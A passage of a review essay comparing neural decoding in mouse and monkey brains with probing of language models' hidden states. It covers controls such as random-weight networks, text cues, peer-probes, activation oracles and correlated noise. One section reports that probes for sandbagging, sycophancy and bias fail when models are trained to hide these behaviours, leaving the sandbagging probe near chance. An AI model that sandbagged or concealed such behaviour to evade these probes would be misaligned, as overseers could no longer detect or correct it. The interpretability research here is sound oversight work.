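Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, small neural networks used as probes recovered the individual digits of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could reliably find the sum until much deeper in the model. Probes that were adding should have found the sum as soon as the digits were available, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes were probably not adding. They also doubt that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. They think the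 probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum, which the model's own last step may fail to decode fully.

This argument is good but incomplete, because later layers may hold the same two numbers in a form that is easier to add. A probe could then add them there even though it could not at layer 5. However, a probe that fitted a single weighted sum to the digit did poorly at every layer, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. That probe should have done well if the sizes of the two numbers lay along straight directions.

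Holding out whole logical structures, as Villuri and colleagues did, stops a probe from memorizing a structure's solution, but it doesn't protect against a general shortcut, which may work on the new structure too.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some would pass by chance.

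Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that neural network research has a counterpart to the dead salmon in brain imaging, because some of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. They propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomized copies. In one test, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and of 20 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those on the random copies.

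The control does not rule out every decoding result. Decoders still identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. They also predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better from the final layers of Pythia-160M, a small model, than from randomized ones.

Failing the comparison with 20 random copies of the trained network is fairly weak evidence against a probe. The p-value is the share of all 21 networks, including the trained one, that score at least as high as the trained one. Its lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single random copy that matches the trained network raises it to 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

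A random network can carry information about sentiment because different words produce different vectors whatever the weights are. A probe can then learn that the vectors for words like "awful" go with bad reviews. The salmon result was a statistical accident, but the random network does contain information about the review, as the retina contains information about objects. Shuffling the labels would not expose the problem because it tests only whether the probe has fitted noise. Neuroscientists can also shuffle labels, but they have no randomly wired brain to use as a control.

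### Cues in the text

A probe can also succeed by recognizing where its examples came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell apart three kinds of reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B. Each kind came from a different collection of questions, so the probe's 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40 could have come from recognizing the collection alone. One collection offers two possible answers per question and the others offer four. The probe was still nearly perfect at telling apart the two that offer four, so they must differ in some other way, such as vocabulary or subject.

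The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that a regression could predict from the collection, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole result, but the experiment cannot establish that because each kind of reasoning came from exactly one collection. Removing the collection therefore also removes the kind of reasoning, regardless of what the model encodes.

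Mixing the labels within each source keeps a decoder from predicting the label by recognizing the source. Half of the training requests in *Structured but Silent* come from sets of eight that share a scenario and contain one request of each class, so the decoder cannot infer the class from the scenario.

Text can also reveal the answer more directly. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The system prompt or the model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the behavior, and filtering out those tokens lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without putting the behavior into words. On these models, the AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 for the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.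 A probe with an AUC of 0.51 performs near chance and is no use for detecting silent sandbagging. The special training may have changed how the models represent the behavior, so these scores don't prove that the hidden states contain no trace of it.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUC went from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. The probes still separated malicious from harmless requests, although the paper treats the result as a collapse. A useless signal would score 0.5, and a score below 0.10 means the probes ranked the requests almost perfectly backwards. This is probably because the edited malicious requests had more of the features the probes use to identify harmless requests than the harmless ones did.

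Some probes survive tests of this kind. *Structured but Silent* includes 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report headed "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The heading suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. Llama's probes got all three labels right on 60.5% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for three classifiers that used only the text, so the probes must use more than the cues those classifiers found. The misleading wording still lowered the probes' accuracy, which was 94.0% on ordinary requests. The study reports the models' own answers only for ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how large the decoder-behavior gap is on the misleading ones.

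### Visible mistakes and faulty labels

When a model writes a longer answer, the answer itself provides clues that a probe can use. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it seemed complete.

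| Model and labels | Ten visible features (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword labels | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, strict grading | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, lenient grading | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The visible features matched or beat the probe because the models tended to write fragments and half-finished conclusions when they failed. Combining the features with the probe did not improve prediction. Before the model began to answer, four measures of problem difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new problems better than any probe did.

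The keyword labels were also unreliable. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, and 15.7% of the answers did. When two strong language models graded the same answers strictly, only 5.5% passed. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on visible properties such as its length, so any hidden state that encodes those properties will predict the label, even if it contains nothing about logic. Testing on new structures does not expose this problem, because the same faulty rule labels the new answers. The best control is to regrade the answers with a more reliable method and check whether the probe's advantage remains.

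Villuri and colleagues argue that free-form answers contain too many visible clues for this design to show that a model knows more than it writes, so they switched to questions with one-word answers. They do not conclude that the hidden states contain no additional knowledge. The problem affects Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions less, because the wording of the answers provided almost no clues.

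### Probes on another model's hidden states

A text classifier may miss information that only a capable language model could work out from a question. A stricter control is to train the probe on the hidden states of a different model that has read the same question. In Villuri and colleagues' verification task, a probe trained on Phi-3.5's hidden states had an AUC of 0.990, higher than the 0.964 for a probe trained on the smallest Qwen model's own states.

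Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this control to a different task, predicting from a question whether a model will answer it correctly. Using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a *self-probe* on the model's own hidden states and *peer-probes* on those of other models. The self-probe had no reliable advantage on the full test sets. Much of its accuracy therefore came from information equally available in other models, such as how hard the question was.

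A small advantage for the self-probes could have gone unnoticed, because the two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that predicts one model's success therefore usually predicts the other's. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the self-probes now had a small but mostly significant lead, which emerged about a quarter of the way through the network and grew toward the later layers. They had no lead on mathematical questions.

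The factual advantage is small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the peers, the largest lead, averaged over layers, was 0.034. This was for Gemma on a set of trivia questions, where the AUC rose only from about 0.50 to 0.53. Restricting the comparison to questions where the two models' results differ also puts the peer-probe at a disadvantage, because anything in the peer's hidden states about its own success predicts the wrong result for the other model. The lead may therefore overstate the information available to the self-probe.

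A good peer-probe shows that the original model's hidden states are not a special source of the information, though both models may have it. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model has private knowledge of its own mistakes, but it matters less to the question of whether the model has represented the correct answer.

### When the decoder is a language model

A logistic regression begins with no knowledge of the world, so anything it adds must come from its training examples. Some newer decoders are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They can draw these answers from knowledge gained in their own training as well as from the activations.

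*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly. The same model, given only the original text, also answered 64% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68% correct answers, compared with 61% and 27% for the two methods.

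The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When each person's nationality and tastes fitted stereotypes about their name, the better decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these details among the people and trained a new model on the result, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes more often than the facts the model had learned. Both decoding methods scored zero when the names and details were made-up words. This result is harder to interpret, because a decoder would have difficulty producing a word that was not in its training data, even if the activations contained it.

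The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the invented facts and took activations from a model that had not been trained on them. The better of the two original methods still answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain the lowest scores but not the highest. At least some of the correct answers must have come from the decoder's memory.

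Anthropic's *activation oracles* are a more broadly trained version of this idea. Each one is usually a copy of the model under study, trained to answer many kinds of questions about that model's activations. In one test, the researchers extracted activations from a model that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, before that model was taught the secret, so it could not have learned the word during training. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks.

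Anthropic also warns that an oracle may draw a conclusion that the original model never drew. A model may represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might make that inference itself, and its answer would then look like the model's own conclusion.

Later tests found several cases of this kind. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers asked an oracle why a reasoning model had gone back on an earlier step. The oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the point where the researchers had taken the activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, its answers came mostly from its own knowledge. The paper describes the simplest control, which is to ask the same question without activations. Without them, the oracle answered questions on the censored topics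 more readily, so its earlier answers were not evidence that it had read anything from the model. The oracles did better on narrower tasks, such as detecting subtle changes that researchers had made to a model's activations before those changes showed in its text.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports a similar weakness in *natural language autoencoders*, which also turn activations into written explanations. These explanations sometimes contain false claims about the text the model has just read, although the general theme is usually right. Researchers can catch these errors by looking at the text, but an explanation of what the model concluded is much harder to check because the text does not contain the answer.

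## Correlated noise and how much information there is to read

A decoder that combines thousands of neurons can outperform any single neuron because much of each neuron's noise is independent of the others'. Suppose N neurons respond equally strongly to a change in the stimulus. Adding up their responses makes the signal N times larger. If their noise is independent, its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √N, because the fluctuations partly cancel. D-prime, the ratio of the signal to this standard deviation, therefore grows in proportion to √N, and its square, which measures information, grows in proportion to N.

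Shared noise can stop this growth. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1, the noise in the sum eventually grows as fast as the signal. The d-prime of the sum then never exceeds 1/√0.1 (about 3.2) times that of a single neuron.

As a grating turns clockwise, some neurons in a real population fire more and others fire less. If arousal makes all of them fire more, a decoder can cancel that effect and keep the signal by subtracting one group's activity from the other's. The average strength of the correlations is therefore a poor guide to how much information the neurons carry. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews cases in which shared noise is harmless or even helpful. The harm depends on how closely the pattern of shared noise across the neurons resembles the pattern of the signal.

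### The limit on information

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, worked out which pattern of noise sets a limit. Let *m* list how much each neuron's average response changes per degree of change in the stimulus. The limiting noise moves the population along *m* itself, so on each trial the neurons respond as if someone had turned the stimulus by a small random angle. Let *e* be the variance of that angle. If S₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, the total covariance is

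S = S₀ + e·mmᵀ.

Now suppose a decoder with weights *w* estimates the angle of the stimulus. A change of one degree in the stimulus should change the average estimate by one degree, so w·m = 1. The variance of the estimate is then

wᵀSw = wᵀS₀w + e(w·m)² = wᵀS₀w + e.

Better weights can reduce the first term, but they leave *e* untouched. The smallest possible first term is 1/I₀, where I₀ is the information the neurons would carry without the limiting noise. Since information is one divided by the variance of the best estimate,

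1/I = 1/I₀ + e, which gives I = I₀/(1 + e·I₀).

Adding neurons increases I₀, but I can never exceed 1/e. The table shows what happens when e = 0.1 and each neuron adds 0.01 to I₀.

| Neurons | Information without limiting noise | Information with limiting noise | D-prime for a one-degree difference, with limiting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
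| 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.1 |

This noise is very hard to see in pairs of neurons. In the example, it accounts for only about a thousandth of each neuron's variance, so the noise correlation it produces between two similar neurons is about 0.001. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect larger, harmless correlations to hide it in real recordings. They found that the noise's effect on information is easier to detect, using the performance of fairly simple decoders.

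Limiting noise plausibly originates in sensory neurons. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that a large cortical population often gets its information from a much smaller population of these neurons. Noise in the smaller population travels along the same pathway as the signal, so the larger population cannot separate the two. The inner ear's balance sensors are one such small population, with only about 6,000 neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Output of Single Neurons Can Predict Behavior on Perceptual Tests*.

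### How correlated noise changes the gap

Limiting noise makes the gap between decoder and behavior smaller, because the decoder can't remove it either. Suppose a decoder reads all 100,000 neurons in the example while the animal's brain uses only 1,000 of them. Without limiting noise, the brain would get 10 of the 1,000 available units of information, an efficiency of 1%. With limiting noise, it would get 5 of 9.9, an efficiency of about 50%. The brain ignores 99,000 neurons in both cases, but using them would add 990 units without limiting noise and only 4.9 with it.

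A researcher who overlooks limiting noise can find a gap that isn't there. This can happen when a laboratory combines neurons recorded at different times, because the data lack their shared noise. In the example, 10,000 such neurons would appear to carry 100 units of information when the real population carries 9.1, and the decoder's d-prime would be 3.3 times too high. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality*, which compares three visual areas using separately recorded neurons, acknowledges that its data lack noise correlations that the real populations probably have. It reports that the differences between areas held up when its model included such correlations. A comparison between areas can therefore remain valid even when the total information in each area is uncertain.

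Correlated noise can also cause a real gap if a decoder can cancel the noise but the animal's brain doesn't. *The Effects of Population Tuning and Trial-by-Trial Variability on Information Encoding and Behavior* (Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a readout that ignores correlations and weights each neuron by its signal divided by its own noise variance. In the earlier two-unit example, this readout would give the second unit no weight and be only 36% efficient.

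Ignoring limiting noise, by contrast, doesn't make a readout worse because, as Nogueira and colleagues note, the best weights point in the same direction whether or not this noise is present. So if a readout falls short because it ignores correlations, the shortfall must come from noise that a better readout could have removed.

### How much limiting noise mice have

Limiting noise is hard to measure directly because a decoder's errors also include noise that would average out with more neurons. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, separate the two kinds of noise by dividing the recorded neurons into halves, training a decoder on each half, and comparing the decoders' errors on the same trials. Noise confined to one half affects only that half's estimate, while limiting noise pushes both estimates the same way. The covariance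 of the errors therefore estimates *e*.

Le and Wei tested the method on simulated neurons. Fluctuations that raised or lowered every neuron's activity together produced large noise correlations, but the two decoders' errors were mostly uncorrelated. When they instead shifted the stimulus randomly by about 5 degrees, the noise correlations looked much like those of independent neurons, but the decoders' errors were strongly correlated. Only the second simulation contained limiting noise, and the method correctly detected it there.

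Le and Wei then applied their method to existing recordings from mice. In cells that track which way a mouse's head is pointing, the limiting noise had a standard deviation of about 8 degrees. This fits a common model of these cells, in which activity forms a bump on a ring and noise moves the whole bump. The recordings included only 100 to 200 cells at a time, and the decoding error was still falling as they added more, so an ordinary decoder could not have revealed the limit.

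Le and Wei estimated the limiting noise in the primary visual cortex from the recordings of Stringer and colleagues, whose decoder far outperformed mice. The noise was 0.82 degrees when gratings could have any tilt, and 0.26 degrees in a second experiment where all the gratings were tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Earlier studies with about 1,000 neurons or fewer, including that of Kafashan and colleagues, generally implied more than 5 degrees. Le and Wei got about 4 degrees when they applied ordinary decoding to similarly small samples of Stringer and colleagues' neurons, which suggests that the earlier estimates were too high partly because the samples were small.

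The size of the limiting noise determines whether mice perform worse than the information in their visual cortex allows. If the noise is 5 degrees, even a perfect reader of the visual cortex would need a difference of about 8.4 degrees to be right 80% of the time, which is no better than the best mice, whose published threshold is 6.6 degrees. With 0.82 degrees of noise, a perfect reader would need only 1.4 degrees. If the 6.6-degree threshold also corresponds to 80% correct, those mice use about 4% of the available information, or less than 1% if the limiting noise is 0.26 degrees.

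eLife published Le and Wei's paper with its reviews, and the journal's editors call the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete. One reviewer points out that other kinds of shared noise may affect both halves when the number of neurons is limited. The reviewer also worries that the two decoders learn from the same trials. If the animal was by chance more aroused during the training trials for one stimulus, both decoders would learn the same misleading adjustment and make similar errors later.

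Another reviewer notes that the estimate of 0.26 degrees rose to about 0.6 when Le and Wei used fewer trials from the same recordings, so more trials might also have lowered the 0.82-degree figure. All three problems would probably make the limiting noise look larger than it is. Correcting them would raise the estimate of how much information the visual cortex holds and widen the gap with behavior.

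### Whether the information has a limit at all

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analyzed the same recordings of responses to gratings between 43 and 47 degrees and concluded that the information has no limit. They broke the noise into independent patterns of activity across the neurons, each with its own variance. A pattern contributes a lot of information if much of the signal lies along it and its noise is small. They then studied how the variances and the overlap with the signal changed with the size of randomly chosen subsets of neurons.

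The overlap grew with a pattern's variance raised to a power, γ. A larger γ means that more of the signal lies along the noisiest patterns. If γ is 1, information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and if γ is 2, it levels off. The critical value depends on a second number, α, which describes how the variances change with the size of the subset:

γ_critical = (2 + α)/(1 + α).

In one mouse, α was 0.164, which gives a critical γ of 1.86. The measured γ was 1.42, so the noise overlapped with the signal enough to slow the growth of information but not enough to stop it. The other four mice gave the same result, and correcting for the limited number of trials did not change it. In the first mouse, information grew as N to the power 0.52, roughly the square root of the number of neurons.

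Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, so their conclusion depends on the same pattern continuing in much larger populations, where a very small amount of limiting noise might first become apparent. They also proved that if information in random subsets of neurons does level off, the noise responsible must lie along the signal, which agrees with Moreno-Bote and colleagues.

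Whichever side of this disagreement is right, the mouse's primary visual cortex would carry far more information than the mice's choices reflect. The area has about 14 times as many neurons as the 20,000 in these recordings. Under Moosavi and colleagues' growth rule, it would carry about four times as much information as the recorded neurons. Under Le and Wei's estimate of 0.26 degrees, it would carry only about a third more, because Stringer and colleagues' decoder already performed as if its noise were about 0.3 degrees.

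A more serious uncertainty is that these mice were only looking at the gratings, and training may change the noise. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) followed neurons in the visual area V4 while monkeys learned to discriminate between images. The neurons became more redundant, as predicted by a theory that learning spreads the same information across more neurons. Another theory had predicted that they would become less redundant. If the same happens in mice as in these monkeys, recordings from untrained animals may overstate how much additional information a trained animal's brain could get by reading more neurons.

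### Which features of the noise predict behavior

Nogueira and colleagues used recordings from four monkeys doing three tasks to test whether correlations affect an animal's performance as the theory predicts. Two tasks involved the direction of moving dots, and one involved attending to a location. They split d-prime into two factors. The *population signal* is the distance between the average responses to the two stimuli. The *projected precision* is high when noise along the line between those averages is low. They also measured the average correlation between pairs of neurons and the overall level of activity.

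These four quantities tend to vary together, so a simple comparison might attribute an effect to the wrong one. Nogueira and colleagues drew thousands of random samples of trials from each recording. To test one quantity, they kept only the samples in which the other three were close to their usual values. They then compared the monkey's performance between samples where the chosen quantity was high and samples where it was low.

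In one monkey, accuracy was 1.59% higher in samples with a strong population signal and 0.53% higher in those with high precision. The average correlation made a difference of 0.06%, which was not statistically significant. Results were broadly similar in the other monkeys, although overall activity also predicted performance in one. These results support the theoretical claim that the direction of shared noise matters more than its average strength.

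The results also matched a simulated brain that read 1,000 neurons with the best possible weights. This is weaker evidence that real monkeys read their neurons well, because a brain that always lost 90% of the information would also do better on trials where the neurons carried more of it. The researchers also analyzed at most ten neurons at a time, too few to show how much information the whole area contained.

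### Little information read well, or much information read badly

A single neuron's activity can predict an animal's choice, even when the stimulus stays the same. Researchers measure this with the *choice correlation*, the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus over repeated trials. If the brain weights neurons optimally, a neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's. With 10,000 equally sensitive neurons and independent noise, each would have a choice correlation of only 0.01, which is too small to detect in an ordinary experiment, but measured choice correlations are often much larger.

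In *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, Pitkow, Liu and colleagues (2015) describe two possible reasons why single neurons predict an animal's choices. The neurons may share noise that limits their information, so that each neuron carries a large part of the little available and the animal does not do much better than a single neuron. Or the population may contain a great deal of information, but the brain reads it so badly that shared noise it could have removed drives the choice. Either explanation produces large choice correlations, so the correlations alone cannot show which is true.

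In the study, monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Choice correlations in the brainstem, the cerebellum and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), a cortical area that responds to self-motion, were consistent with the brain reading limited information almost perfectly. Choice correlations were even larger in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), yet VIP did not appear to influence behavior.

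*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) compared two areas of the monkey brain, MSTd and VIP, whose typical neurons were about equally sensitive. When the monkeys relied on their sense of balance, choice correlations in MSTd were 1.11 times what the best readout would produce, a ratio not significantly different from 1. In VIP, they were 2.37 times what the best readout would produce. Yet silencing MSTd with a drug made the monkeys worse at the task, while silencing VIP had no significant effect.

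The team built a model of each explanation and found that both could fit these results.

| | Much information, read badly | Little information, read well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the information the brain uses | About 2.5/N, or 0.25% at 1,000 neurons | About 79% at any number of neurons |
| Weight on MSTd compared with VIP | 0.8 times | 14 times |
| Predicted choice correlations in MSTd after silencing VIP | 2.2 times as large | 0.9 times as large |

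In the model with much information, the brain reads only the noisiest pattern of activity in each area and gives VIP too much weight. An estimate from MSTd alone has a noise variance of 15, and one from VIP alone has a variance of 45. Combining them with the weights in the table gives a variance of about 17, while the best weights for the same two patterns would give about 11. Silencing VIP lowers the variance slightly, to 15, because the brain loses a useful signal but also a lot of noise. Silencing MSTd raises it to 45, because only VIP's estimate is left.

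In the model with little information, the brain nearly ignores VIP, so silencing it has little effect. VIP neurons still predict the choice because they share noise with MSTd neurons, which do affect it. So a neuron can have a large choice correlation without contributing to the choice.

Neither model has passed a decisive test. The model with much information used noise measured in pairs of neurons and correctly predicted the effects of silencing without being fitted to behavior. However, it works only if noise in the two areas is uncorrelated, which nobody had measured. With even a weak correlation, the model predicts that silencing VIP would improve the monkeys' performance, and it did not. The model with little information avoids this problem, but Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues estimated its limiting noise from the monkeys' thresholds after silencing. Its high efficiency therefore partly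 reflects the assumption that the monkeys' performance reveals how much information there is.

The last row of the table suggests a better experiment, which is to silence VIP while recording from MSTd. If choice correlations in MSTd doubled, the brain had been reading a large amount of information badly. If they stayed about the same, there had been little information to read. This experiment would not require measuring the noise correlations.

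Mice and monkeys may also differ. The mouse visual cortex seems to contain much more information about tilt than the mouse uses, while the balance signals in monkey MSTd are more consistent with limited information. The monkeys had trained extensively on the task, and signals about self-motion start from a small number of sensors.

### What could take the place of noise in a language model

A language model produces the same hidden state each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it has no noise correlations. A probe also reads every coordinate of a hidden state from the same run, so researchers don't have to combine measurements from different runs, as they do when neurons are recorded on different days. Therefore, neither noise between trials that limits information nor a small sample of neurons can explain why a language model fails to use information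 that a probe can decode.

Variation between prompts is the closest substitute. Two questions with the same correct answer can differ in topic, length and wording, and each difference changes the hidden state. A probe's d-prime measures its signal relative to this *nuisance variation*. For example, the noise in the d-primes that Villuri and colleagues reported was variation between questions.

The formula for limiting noise also applies to linear readouts of these states. If a change of topic moves the hidden state in the same way as a change from a valid to an invalid argument, no set of weights can separate the two at that layer. This would limit the probe and the model's own last step equally, shrinking the gap between them. The gap would widen if the probe cancelled nuisance variation that the model didn't.

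However, a probe may learn to cancel variation found only in its training data. In the two-unit example, if the noise correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8 in a new set of prompts, the best decoder's subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The original decoder's accuracy then falls from 80% to 62%, while a readout that uses only the first unit still gets 69%.

Such failures were large for the misleading requests in *Structured but Silent* and the edited requests in *The Illusion of Intent*. The new wording may have changed the average hidden states as well as the variation around them, so these results don't isolate the effect of correlations. But they do show that a probe's advantage on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

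A language model has to use the same unembedding matrix for every prompt, while researchers can fit a probe to a single task. This difference may explain some of the gap between the probe and the model. Villuri and colleagues tested their probe on logical structures it hadn't been trained on, but not on new topics, so it could still have learned to cancel variation specific to the 20 training topics. A stronger test would compare the probe with the model's own answers when both the structures and the topics are new.

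Later stages of the brain cannot remove limiting noise, because nothing in the neurons' activity distinguishes it from the signal. Nuisance variation in a language model is different, because the prompt determines it and later layers can use the rest of the prompt to remove it. In Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, for example, logical validity became much easier to read from layer 4 to layer 16. A true limit on information at layer 4 would have made this impossible. The questions themselves did not set the limit either, since a probe did better on another model's hidden states.

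#### Interference between features

Nuisance variation may be hard to avoid because a network can represent more features than its hidden state has coordinates, which researchers call *superposition*. The features' directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others.

A simple calculation shows how this could resemble noise. Two random directions in a space with 1,000 coordinates have a typical overlap of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If 100 other features are active, each as strong as the one of interest, their overlaps add up to interference with a standard deviation of about √(100/1,000), or 0.32. A readout along the feature's own direction would therefore have a signal of 1 with noise of about 0.32.

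Unlike limiting noise, this interference shrinks as the number of coordinates increases. A probe can often reduce it further by choosing weights that avoid the interfering features, if there are not too many. The model's unembedding matrix has less freedom to do this because it has to work for every token and topic. Interference could therefore produce a real gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, similar to the gap that arises when a brain ignores correlations it could have used.

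The calculation shows only that this is possible. Features in trained networks aren't arranged at random, and those that often appear together may overlap more or less than they would by chance. Researchers could test the idea by removing the interfering features from the hidden state, leaving the signal in place, and checking whether the model's own answers improve. If they don't, interference isn't what limits the model's performance.

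Le and Wei's method could help separate the two kinds of nuisance variation. Researchers could train one probe on half of a hidden state's coordinates and another on the rest, then compare their errors on new prompts with the same answer. Strongly correlated errors would suggest variation that resembles the signal throughout the hidden state, while weakly correlated errors would suggest interference that more coordinates could average out. The eLife reviewer's warning would apply too, so each probe should have its own training prompts.

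#### Randomness in choosing the answer

Language models do have one source of real randomness, which is the choice of each token. When a model samples between YES and NO, the chance of YES depends on the logit margin and on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is:

chance of YES = 1/(1 + e^(−margin/temperature)),

where *e* is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. This is equivalent to adding random noise to the margin and then checking whether the result is positive. At a temperature of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A model with a margin of 2 in favor of the right answer would give it 88% of the time, although always choosing the higher logit would make it right every time.

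Sampling noise can cause a real gap between what a probe decodes and what the model outputs, because it enters after the hidden state that the probe reads, much as noise can enter an animal's decision after the recorded brain area. It is easy to remove by comparing the logits directly or taking the most common answer from many samples. Sampling noise is not the main cause of the gap in factual knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, since even 1,000 samples often contained no correct answer.

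The randomness has a larger effect when a model writes out its reasoning. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next step, so two runs of the same prompt can soon have different hidden states. If one run includes a wrong intermediate result, every coordinate of the later hidden states may reflect that mistake. This is the nearest counterpart to limiting noise in the brain, because the error enters with the input and follows the same path as the signal. Unlike a neuroscientist, a researcher studying a model can see which token introduced the error, replace it and run the model again.

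## Information that is encoded but not used for the task

A decoder can recover any information present in neural activity, whether or not the animal needs it. *Task-irrelevant encoding* is information that an internal state carries but that does not help produce the response under study. A decoder for such information can be more accurate than the animal's behavior even if the neurons share no noise and later stages weight their signals perfectly for the task.

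Some of this information comes with the input. A mouse reporting which side a grating is on also sees the grating's contrast, and the text of an argument that a language model has to judge also contains information about its topic. Each layer of the model adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so such details can persist for many layers.

Other information serves a different task. Stringer and colleagues suggested this for the fine detail about tilt in the mouse's visual cortex. In language models, attention lets later positions use a hidden state, so the state may contain information that isn't needed to predict the next token but is needed to predict a token 50 words later.

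Decodable information can also be a trace of an action that the animal has already chosen. Copies of the motor command and sensory signals caused by the movement spread through the brain. A decoder that reads only a perfect copy of the choice will be right exactly as often as the animal, so this alone can't make the decoder more accurate than the animal. But it can make a brain area seem to have contributed to the decision.

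### Movement and reward signals throughout the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory's recordings show how widespread such signals are. Meshulam and colleagues had enough neurons to analyze 201 brain areas. In 163 of them, they could decode how fast the mouse was turning the wheel, and in nearly all, they could decode whether it had just received a reward or an error signal. In most areas, the activity of more than half the neurons varied with movement of the nose, paws or tongue, or with pupil size.

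Far fewer neurons encoded the grating itself. Once the researchers held the mouse's choice and the other task variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished a grating on the left from one on the right in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared. The share was at most about 10% even in the visual cortex, perhaps because many neurons there responded to other parts of the visual field. About 4% of neurons encoded the coming choice in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved.

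Decoding alone can't separate signals for the stimulus, the choice and movement. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials, so a decoder could identify the grating's side 81% of the time from an area that contained only the choice. Movement also follows a similar course from trial to trial, so neural activity can easily appear to predict it by chance. Meshulam and colleagues therefore tested how well the same neural activity predicted wheel movements from other sessions, and counted only the accuracy above that baseline.

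Reward signals create a more serious problem for measuring the decoder-behavior gap. The choice and its outcome together reveal the correct answer on every trial, including those the mouse got wrong. A flexible decoder that used activity recorded after the outcome could therefore beat the mouse without any information about the grating. Researchers avoid this by using only activity from before the response. A probe has the same advantage if it reads a model's hidden state after a user has corrected the model.

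Even the choice signals that precede the movement are ambiguous. They can't reflect sensations caused by turning the wheel, but they may reflect preparation to turn it. Meshulam and colleagues could not determine which areas contributed to the decision.

### Comparing correct and incorrect trials

One way to test whether an animal uses encoded information is to show the same stimulus many times and see whether the neural signal differs when the animal makes a mistake. *Choice probability* measures this difference as the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for using a neuron's responses to predict which of two choices the animal made, so 0.5 is chance.

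If a neural signal indicates the wrong answer when the animal errs, the animal may be relying on that signal. But the decision could also be influencing the sensory neurons. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* raises this possibility for MSTd and VIP, the two monkey brain areas involved in judging self-motion. Noise shared with neurons that do drive the choice would also make the signal match the animal's errors.

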